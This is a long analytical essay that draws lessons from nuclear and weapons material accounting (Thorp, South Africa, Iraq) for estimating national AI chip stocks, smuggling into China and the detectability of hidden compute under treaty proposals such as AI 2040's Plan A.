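Thorp, at Sellafield in north-west England, dissolved spent reactor fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), a paper by staff of the operating group, describes how the plant kept its accounts. When fuel arrived, accountants calculated its contents from the reactor's operating records. After dissolving the fuel in acid, workers weighed and sampled the liquid in one of two accountancy tanks to get a second figure. The percentage difference between the two figures, called the shipper-receiver difference, normally stayed within ±0.45%.

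The tanks hung from rods so that the operators could weigh them accurately. From 1996 the operators stirred the liquid for longer, and in part-filled tanks, to see whether this would improve the measurements. The stirring made the tanks swing more, and a feed pipe to one of them cracked from metal fatigue, perhaps by July 2004, and broke in mid-January 2005.

Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives the dates from the operator's inquiry. The accounts for fuel processed in July and August 2004 showed a difference of 0.59%, slightly outside the normal range. On 17 March 2005 the accountants found a difference of 3% for the next batch, which the plant had finished in January. An independent check confirmed it, but staff assumed it was a calculation error and kept working. Early figures for a third batch seemed normal. By mid-April final calculations gave differences of 3.9%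 and 9%, and the safeguards staff asked for a camera inspection. On 20 April the camera showed about 83,000 litres of acid and dissolved fuel on the floor of a sealed concrete cell.

Two days before the discovery, the balance gave a good estimate of the loss, indicating that about 19 tonnes of uranium were missing. *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a case study by Livens and Bodel that draws on the British safety regulator's investigation, puts the leak at 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium. At the liquid's usual concentration of 250 grams of uranium per litre, 83,000 litres would contain about 21 tonnes. The steel lining of the cell caught all of it, so nothing left the building.

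Burrows and colleagues say that Thorp had reprocessed more than 5,700 tonnes of fuel since 1994. The missing 22 tonnes were 0.4% of that, so a single balance for all ten years could have shown a difference within the normal range. Separate balances for each batch made the loss noticeable.

The leak took so long to find partly because the accounts were slow. About two months passed between the pipe's final break and the 3% figure, and in that time the plant finished one batch and ran the whole of the next. Livens and Bodel note that the calculations could take more than a month after a batch ended, and that their purpose was to show compliance with non-proliferation commitments. They were not designed to detect leaks, and the plant's safety case assumed that other instruments would do so within days.

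Those instruments had shown signs of the leak since the summer. A sample from the cell's drainage sump on 28 August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, but a computer link was down, and nobody entered the faxed result until after the leak was discovered. Two later samples from another sump also contained uranium, but nobody acted on them. The level gauge had a stuck part and read too low. It had also raised more than 100 spurious alarms, of which operators investigated only two, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). Computer records provided a second balance by comparing the liquid sent to the accountancy tanks with the liquid that arrived. The discrepancies were growing, but operators did not routinely look at them.

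Even after the 3% figure came, another month went by. Staff told the inquiry they had believed that a loss this large had to be a paperwork error, not a leak. They regarded Thorp as a new plant built to the highest standard, although an earlier leak, found in 1998, had gone unnoticed for years. The regulator's report, as quoted by Bellona (2007), a Norwegian environmental group, found "an absence of a questioning attitude", even towards the accountancy data. People who are sure that material cannot be missing tend to blame the arithmetic, as a chip analyst does when lowering an assumed yield until the gap disappears.

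The accountants also worked in a different department from the people who could stop the plant. Operations managers did not know how worried the safeguards staff were until after three high figures in a row, and they then postponed the requested inspection from the weekend to the Monday. In *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG Thorp* (2006), a review for Greenpeace International, the engineer John Large concluded that managers put production ahead of the material accounts. Greenpeace campaigns against reprocessing, but the operator's own dates support much of the criticism.

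IAEA and European inspectors were at Thorp continuously, with their own instruments. Their presence did not prevent the delay.

### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its stock of nuclear material that autumn. For more than a decade it had run an enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, that no inspector had visited. Counting the declared uranium could not show whether any had been left out, so the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete.

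The inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. They went through its old operating records and compared the uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, going in and coming out:

Uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted waste + losses

An estimate based on the plant's capacity would have been too high, because a chemical reaction inside the equipment destroyed much of the uranium gas in 1979 and the plant made no more highly enriched uranium until 1981. The operating records covered this interruption. Chip accountants face the same problem when they multiply a fab's rated monthly capacity by twelve.

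In 1992 the IAEA reported an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235 balance but gave no figure for it. Such a balance is very sensitive to the uranium-235 content of the waste. For every 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.02 percentage points in that content shifts the result by 20 kilograms, close to the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. After more work on the records and the material, the agency concluded in 1993 that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced, given the uncertainties, though this did not rule out a diversion smaller than those uncertainties.

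In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government had declared the uranium from the bombs without disclosing its former use, and the inspectors' first round of accounting had not exposed it. The inspectors then audited transfers between the state nuclear company and the arms maker and concluded that the arms maker had returned all the uranium. They were confident in this partly because the government let them visit almost any site they asked for and question people who had worked on the programme.

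### Iraq's missiles, bombs and growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of them itself and kept few records. UN inspectors tried until 1998, and again for a few months before the 2003 war, to establish what weapons had existed and what had happened to them.

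They did best with missiles. Iraq had imported 819 Scud-type missiles from the Soviet Union, and the inspectors' report of January 1999 set out what had happened to them:

| Use or fate | Missiles |
|---|---|
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 |
| Fired in the 1991 Gulf War | 93 |
| Used in tests and development | 69 |
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Destroyed under UN supervision | 48 |
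| Secretly destroyed by Iraq | 85 |

The inspectors examined the remains of the secretly destroyed missiles and could account for 83 of the 85. That left two of the 819 missiles unaccounted for.

The most important discovery came from tracking growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Foreign suppliers had sold Iraq tonnes of it in the late 1980s, and by early 1995 the inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but the inspectors estimated that hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing amount was about 85 years' supply of a product that spoils. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, and after a senior official defected the next month, it admitted putting them into weapons.

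Iraq declared that it had used about 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document gave the number as 13,000. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the 6,500 missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February he warned of the 1,000 tonnes that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." Governments that favoured war were less careful. In his State of the Union address that January, President George W. Bush had listed quantities of anthrax, botulinum toxin and nerve agent that Iraq had not accounted for.

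The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up after the invasion to search for the weapons, judged in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found only a few old, abandoned chemical munitions and no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scuds. It was less sure about biological weapons, concluding that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining agent in 1991 and 1992, though the group lacked evidence to document this fully. One Iraqi scientist told interrogators that her team had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been afraid to admit it. Even an honest declaration by Iraq in 2003 would therefore have left a gap, because the people who could have explained it had reasons to stay silent and the records did not exist.

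### Size, age and cause

| Case | Period | Gap | Records | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plutonium | 65 years | 2.4–2.8 tonnes, 2–2.5% of all acquired | Poor before about 1970 | Mostly understated waste and measurement error; part unexplained |
| Thorp | 9 months | 19–22 tonnes of uranium, up to 9% of a batch | Good but slow | Leak inside the plant |
| South Africa | About 12 years | Uranium-235 discrepancy, no total given | Detailed operating logs | Uncertain measurements |
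| Iraq: missiles | Up to 1991 | 2 of 819 | Known deliveries, physical remains | No sign that Iraq kept them |
| Iraq: growth media | Late 1980s to 1995 | 17 tonnes | Foreign sales records | Secret weapons programme |
| Iraq: chemical bombs | 1983–1988 | 6,500 bombs, a third of those declared used | Two conflicting Iraqi records | No stockpile found |

The size of a gap was a poor guide to its cause. The missing bombs amounted to a third of the number Iraq had declared, yet no stockpile turned up. The gap in growth media was more telling because it rested on foreign companies' sales records, which Iraq could not alter, and because Iraq's explanation for it was absurd. The bomb figures depended on how many bombs Iraq had dropped during a war, a number both documents may have recorded incorrectly. For chips, a gap between a foreign supplier's deliveries and a count of the chips deserves more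 suspicion than a gap that depends on the country's chip failure rate.

Records of what left the stock were the weak point in the American and Iraqi cases, and chip records have the same weakness. Suppose the invented country's recyclers scrapped 70,000 chips but logged only 10,000, as poor a record as the early ones at Rocky Flats. The missing entries would create a gap of 60,000 chips, about as large as the country's sigma, even if no chips were diverted.

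Errors in chip records would also be harder to correct later than errors in plutonium records. Buried plutonium stays radioactive for thousands of years, so the Idaho and Rocky Flats studies could revise decades-old figures, and Iraq's missiles left wreckage that inspectors could examine. A shredded and smelted chip leaves nothing to identify. Without verified destruction, even a truthful owner could, like Iraq, be unable to prove that missing items are gone.

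Chips are much easier to account for in another way, because inspectors can count them one by one. This made a large difference in Iraq, where the same inspectors, facing the same uncooperative government, accounted for all but two of 819 Scud missiles but never closed the balance for bulk chemical and biological agents. However, Iraq had bought all its Scuds from one supplier, and 819 missiles are far fewer than a million chips. Serial numbers help only if inspectors also have the maker's list, and chips that pass through several resellers may not be on anyone's list of deliveries to the country being inspected.

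Closing the buildings at Rocky Flats and Hanford recovered about a seventh of the 1994 plutonium gap. The equivalent for chips is spares and unopened crates that are missing from the register. Inspectors should expect some missing chips to turn up when an operator empties a data centre, and should count everything then.

Thorp's problem would be worse for a national chip balance, because company accounts and customs totals appear months after the shipments they describe. A government will also have reasons to prefer to explain a suspicious figure as a clerical error, particularly if the chips belong to an important company or an ally. Someone outside the factory or ministry would need the authority to order a physical check while the figure is still in dispute.

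Chip accountants have a large advantage over those who reconstructed the plutonium balance because most AI chips are only a few years old. The factory logs, invoices and shipping records probably still exist, and the people who made them can still explain them. Inspectors in South Africa relied on both. Companies that delete old records on a fixed schedule could destroy this evidence even if they aren't trying to hide chips. Asking them to keep it would take little effort, and governments could do so before they agree on anything else.

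## Closing a national balance and deciding whether a gap means diversion

Nobody has counted the AI chips in China, and smugglers may have brought in about a third of the country's computing power. Published estimates cover every term of the balance except this count, so an accountant can calculate China's book stock and its uncertainty.

### China at the end of 2025

According to Epoch AI, known allegations of diversion add up to almost 300,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of the computing power that China had legally imported or made by the end of 2025. That legal and domestic stock must therefore be about 1.2 million H100e, of which Huawei produced about 710,000 and Nvidia officially sold about 400,000. The remaining 90,000 covers AMD, smaller Chinese makers and rounding.

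Smuggled chips add 660,000. Most of the stock arrived in 2024 and 2025, so the average chip had been in the country for about a year. Published rates of permanent loss range from 0.5% to 9% a year. At a rate near 2%, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, losses come to about 40,000 H100e.

The table gives the result in thousands of H100e:

| Term | Value | 90% range | Sigma | Share of variance |
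|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output | 710 | 470 to 1,070 | 182 | 17% |
| Official Nvidia imports | 400 | 300 to 500 | 61 | 2% |
| Other legal supply | 90 | 40 to 140 | 30 | under 1% |
| Smuggled imports | 660 | 290 to 1,600 | 398 | 80% |
| Attrition | −40 | −10 to −170 | 49 | 1% |
| Book stock | 1,820 | | 446 | 100% |

Huawei's range is the typical spread in Epoch AI's sales data. The ranges for Nvidia and for other legal supply are judgements. Each sigma is the width of the range divided by 3.29, because the middle 90% of a bell curve spans 3.29 sigmas. The calculation assumes independent errors, an opening stock of zero and no exports.

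Even the official imports are uncertain. Epoch AI puts China's H20 purchases before the 2025 ban at almost $18 billion, or about 1.46 million chips at $12,300 each. But the Institute for Progress wrote that an order for 1.3 million H20s would more than double China's stock of them, which implies that the existing stock was below 1.3 million. At 0.15 H100e per chip, the two estimates differ by at least 24,000 H100e, which is well inside the range in the table.

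Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty in the balance. Its 90% range is 1.3 million H100e wide, about seven times the width of a band of 5% either side of the book stock (about 180,000). Knowing the smuggled total exactly would reduce sigma from 446,000 to about 200,000, which is still 11% of the stock. Knowing Huawei's output exactly instead would reduce sigma only to about 407,000.

The smuggling estimate also has a long upper tail, so the book stock is more likely to be far too low than far too high. If smuggling, Huawei's output and attrition all follow lognormal distributions, the 90% range for the total stock is roughly 1.4 to 2.8 million H100e.

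These shares depend on the unit. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips through 2025 is 466,000 packages, compared with about 1.3 million Ascends from 2024 and 2025 and a similar number of H20s. Smuggled chips would make up about a seventh of the total by number of packages but a third by computing power, because smugglers carry the most powerful models. The shares also differ by use. In CNAS's median case for 2024, smuggled chips made up 6% of the computing capacity China acquired for running models and 10% of what it acquired for training them.

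There is no count of China's stock to compare with the 1.82 million H100e. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) presents a public dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, an estimated 10–20% of the world total. If analysts found 20% of China's stock by compiling a similar dataset, the balance gap would be about 1.46 million H100e. That is more than three sigma, but it would reflect only the sites they had missed.

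Suppose instead that China's government had hidden every smuggled chip and inspectors visited every declared site. The inspectors would count about 1.18 million H100e. China's official records never included the smuggled chips, so the gap against those records would be about zero. The gap against the outside estimate would be about 645,000 H100e, or 1.45 sigma, below the alarm threshold of 1.645 sigma. The hidden chips would not set off the alarm, even though the stock would be about as large as the one xAI, a leading American AI developer, had at the end of 2025.

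If the smuggled chips were running in declared data centres, inspectors would find about 650,000 H100e more than the official records contained. That surplus would be the first direct measurement of smuggled compute.

### The United States and Malaysia

The American balance has larger errors, but they are easier to fix. Epoch AI's figures imply that the five largest American owners hold about 14 million H100e. Smuggling into the United States hardly matters, but the 90% range for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, slightly wider than the range for all smuggling into China. Google could replace its range with a figure from its asset register, but there is no such register for smuggled chips.

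A 5% error in the US stock of 14 million H100e is 700,000 H100e, more than the median estimate of all compute smuggled into China, while the same percentage of China's stock is about 90,000. A treaty that tolerated the same percentage error for both countries would therefore let the United States hide nearly eight times as much as China.

These are the companies' chips, wherever they are located. If a tenth of them are in foreign data centres, an accountant who assumed they were all in the United States would find 1.4 million H100e missing. Government-backed projects abroad, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", also complicate the count. They accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies own most of the chips, according to Epoch AI, so a table of owners lists them under cloud companies and other buyers.

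Comparisons between the two countries also depend on how the analyst rates each chip. IFP estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The two ends of that range come from rating Nvidia's Blackwell chips by their 4-bit and 8-bit performance.

Malaysia's balance consists mostly of trade, and its weakest term is re-exports, which needed no permit before July 2025. C4ADS (2026) traced shipments that prove some chips left, but not how many.

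A transit country is nevertheless the best place to look for a gap, because its stock is small enough to make a loss noticeable. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips equal 27% of the estimated 183,000 that Taiwan shipped to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025. If all 50,000 (about 111,000 H100e) had gone to China, they would be 6% of the stock there, or a quarter of one standard deviation, which is too few to detect in the Chinese balance.

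### Could estimates reach 5%?

Analysts of a possible deal between the United States and China disagree about how accurately each side could estimate the other's stock of AI chips. Optimists expect intelligence agencies to get within 5% fairly easily. They argue that governments will not start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records will exist for most of the stock. They also argue that a government negotiating a deal would have reasons to prove how many chips it holds.

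Sceptics point to the 50% disagreement over Huawei's 2025 output and doubt that the agencies will do better than independent researchers within a few years. They also doubt that either government would trust the other's factory records.

The optimists' argument about records holds for chips that companies bought openly. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's total shipments, for example, came within 2% of the company's own figure. The argument fails for smuggled chips, because their sellers falsify the paperwork from the start. The 50% difference that the sceptics cite arose partly because the two sources counted different things, and better definitions would reduce it. Agencies can also obtain things that researchers cannot, such as a smuggler's ledger or a fab's internal reports. Still, China's sigma would be 11% of the stock even if the smuggling question were settled, so an estimate within 5%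 looks out of reach without Chinese cooperation or very good spies. Chinese agencies probably have an easier job, because American companies publish so much.

Even an estimate within 5% would be of limited use for detecting diversion. If its 90% range is plus or minus 5% of the stock, then 1.645 standard deviations equal that 5%. With the alarm set at a 5% gap, a rival that hid 5% of its chips would trigger it only half the time. The detection rate would reach 95% only if the rival hid 10%.

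How much this matters depends on what the treaty requires. If inspectors never count a share u of the stock, and the country destroys a share d of the rest, the share that survives is:

Surviving share = u + (1 − u) × (1 − d)

With u at 5% and d at 90%, this gives the 14.5% of the earlier example, 45% more than the treaty allows. Dividing the formula by the intended share, 1 − d, shows that the survivors exceed the target by a fraction u × d ÷ (1 − d). With u still at 5%, the excess is 5% for a 50% cut and about 500% for a 99% cut.

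| Share of counted chips destroyed | Survives if 1.5% uncounted | Survives if 5% uncounted | Survives if 35% uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.8% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 41.5% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 35.7% |

The last column is close to China's position if every smuggled chip in the median estimate stayed hidden. A 90% cut would then leave about 780,000 H100e, 660,000 of them hidden from inspectors. Negotiators who want deep cuts would need to settle the smuggling figure first, while a treaty that only capped growth could work with a much less accurate count.

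### Plan A and the last 1.5%

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed public plan that relies on near-complete chip accounts. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In the scenario, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The group expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains why. Most chips are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Customer records from companies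 such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead to the rest.

The plan assumes that each side hides the remaining 1.5% and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, in a world with about 200 million at the start of 2029.

A share of 1.5% would be about 27,000 H100e of China's stock at the end of 2025. To detect a hidden stock of that size 95% of the time, with 5% false alarms, a material balance would need a sigma of about 8,300, less than 2% of its present value. The comparison is a little unfair, because the plan assumes registers and inspections that nobody has today. But inspections of declared sites would not find chips that smugglers have already delivered to undeclared sites, and customer records trace chips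 only as far as the last honest buyer.

If China's declared stock grew before a deal, the chips already smuggled would be a smaller share of it. At 44 million H100e, the 660,000 smuggled H100e would be 1.5% of the stock, exactly the allowance. At the upper end of the smuggling range, the stock would have to pass 100 million H100e for the smuggled chips to fit within the allowance. Either way, there would be little or no room for chips smuggled or hidden after 2025.

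Published failure records do not support the argument of a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who said wear would end a covert project because most GPUs break after about five years of use. At a loss of 2% a year, 82% of a hidden stock would still work after ten years, and at 9% a year, 39% would. A hidden project would lose some of its capacity over the decade that the plan counts on, but would probably keep a large part of it.

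How dangerous those chips are depends on what everyone else has. A reply in the same discussion argued that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, where the declared data centres keep running and improving, but might gain a lot if the world had dismantled its chip factories and destroyed most of its chips. The commenter thought there was a more than 70% chance that espionage would expose such a project. Accounting cannot settle how much advantage the chips would give, but the same 1.5% may be tolerable under one treaty and unacceptable under another.

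In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a system designed to work without trust still requires a great deal of it. The parties have to trust each other's opening declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the rules for what counts as an AI chip. He notes that the scenario goes from immature prototypes to almost complete accounts in about three years, although many of the necessary systems do not exist, according to the project's own assessment. Customer records are another difficulty. Alexander thinks the chip supply is easy to control because the few companies involved are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them, but Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others to bargain for something in return.

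He also cites the group's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A hidden project would take longer than that, so about half the time the inspections could be failing while the danger they were meant to contain still existed.

The plan also lacks a way to decide what a disputed gap means. Each side could destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own in return, and the group hopes this threat will make both comply. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements short of such destruction. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but here the warning would come from experts who often disagree. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, that even a loose arrangement would be better than the status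 quo, and that anyone with a better design was welcome to propose it.

The objection is serious for chip balances. If inspectors in China reported a gap of 1.45 sigma, both sides could truthfully describe it in conflicting ways, the American side as the size of a major secret project and the Chinese side as within the range of ordinary error.

### Judging a gap

Part of the remedy is to agree in advance on how to investigate a gap. An accountant would first remove every cause that is easy to check, such as shipments in transit, spares, crates in storage, legal holdings too small to register, and disposals that owners can prove. Several features of the remaining gap then help distinguish error from diversion.

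The accountant first expresses the gap in sigmas. If the verdict depends on the choice of sigma, as it did for Megaspeed, the next step is to get better records, because arguing about the threshold would not help.

A large surplus in China would deserve as much attention as a shortage in Malaysia, but governments are likely to overlook surpluses because nothing seems to be missing.

A shortage one year and a similar surplus the next suggest a bad count or late records. A shortage that stays near the same percentage of output could come from a wrong yield estimate or steady theft, so the accountant needs to count the chips from some wafer lots directly to tell which. A sudden change is easier to interpret if it follows an event that made diversion more profitable, such as the US restrictions on the H20 in April 2025.

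**A matching surplus elsewhere.** Suppose 10,000 H100s are missing in one country, and inspectors find 9,800 unrecorded H100s in another a few months later. Errors in yields or failure rates would rarely produce such a match, but mistaking billing addresses for chip locations would, so the accountant needs the delivery addresses before concluding that the chips were diverted. Matching serial numbers would leave little doubt that they are the same chips.

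A wrong failure rate affects every owner roughly in proportion to the chips it holds, whereas known diversion is concentrated in a few large cases. If 18,000 of 20,000 missing chips were supposed to be with one distributor, and most were of the latest model, an error in the national average failure rate could not explain the gap. But an accountant who tests 200 honest firms at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect about ten false alarms, so the threshold for any single firm has to be stricter.

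The response to inspectors' questions can help show whether a gap means diversion. Inspectors can ask for purchase orders, lists of serial numbers, repair logs and electricity bills, and set a deadline. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim, including those about chip production. A quick answer that survives a random check is good evidence of innocence. Refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, because companies protect trade secrets, governments protect military sites, and in Iraq fear kept people silent about weapons that no longer existed.

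### What the same gap is worth

Bayes' rule combines these clues with what the accountant believed beforehand. In terms of odds:

Odds of diversion after the gap = odds before × (chance of the gap with diversion ÷ chance of the gap without it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The chance of seeing the gap without diversion matters most, because it can differ nearly a hundredfold between countries with good and bad records.

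In the invented country, errors alone gave a sigma of 63,000 chips, and the alarm sounded at 103,000. The table shows what the same alarm would mean with three sets of records. It assumes that either no chips or 100,000 were diverted, and that the accountant had thought diversion had a 10% chance. In the best case, the factories have handed over their serial numbers and sigma is 38,000. In the worst, sigma is still 63,000, but recyclers fail to record 60,000 scrapped chips, which adds 60,000 to every gap.

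| Records | Chance of the alarm without diversion | Chance with 100,000 diverted | Likelihood ratio | Chance of diversion after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory serial numbers | 0.3% | 47% | about 140 | 94% |
| Original records | 5% | 48% | 9.6 | 52% |
| Unrecorded scrapping | 25% | 82% | 3.3 | 27% |

With serial numbers, an alarm means diversion is almost certain. With unrecorded scrapping, the country is probably honest despite the alarm, even though a diverting country is much more likely than an honest one to set it off. If the accountant had started from a 1% chance of diversion instead of 10%, the three probabilities after an alarm would be 58%, 9% and 3%.

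The table uses only the fact that the gap passed 103,000. An accountant who knows the exact gap can estimate the chance of diversion more accurately by comparing the heights of the two bell curves at that point. For a gap of exactly 103,000 with the original records, the likelihood ratio is 3.9 instead of 9.6, and the chance of diversion is 30%. A gap that barely passes the threshold is weaker evidence than the average alarm because alarms also include much larger gaps.

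Later evidence multiplies the odds again. Suppose 80% of diverters would refuse to hand over their repair logs, and so would 40% of honest owners. A refusal then doubles the odds of diversion, raising its probability from 52% to 68%. This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. An owner with chaotic records is more likely both to have a large innocent gap and to have no logs to hand over, so counting both in full would exaggerate the case for diversion.

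In a real case, the hardest number to find is how often gaps occur without diversion. Megaspeed bought hardware quickly while its data centres were still under construction. If a third of honest companies in that position would have a 37% gap after a site visit, the gap could at most triple the odds of diversion, because the chance of seeing it if diversion occurred cannot exceed 100%. If only 3% would, the gap could multiply the odds by up to 33. Nobody has published this rate. Nvidia or a government could estimate it by counting the chips of several dozen fast-growing cloud companies chosen at random, whether or not anyone suspects them.

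Past cases from nuclear and weapons accounting are a poor guide to how often a gap means diversion. One of the six gaps compared earlier came from a secret programme, but historians remember those six because they were unusual.

The investigators' next step should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A request for serial numbers takes little effort, so even a 5% chance of diversion can justify one. Unannounced inspections are more expensive and carry a political risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander guesses that Plan A's chip rules would raise chip prices by only a few percent, while the price of computing power falls by about 30% a year. He treats the expansion of government power through enforcement as a separate harm, and frequent false alarms would make it worse. Sanctioning a company or destroying a rival's data centres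 should require identified chips in the wrong place, because a government that acted on the 52% in the table would punish an honest country almost half the time.
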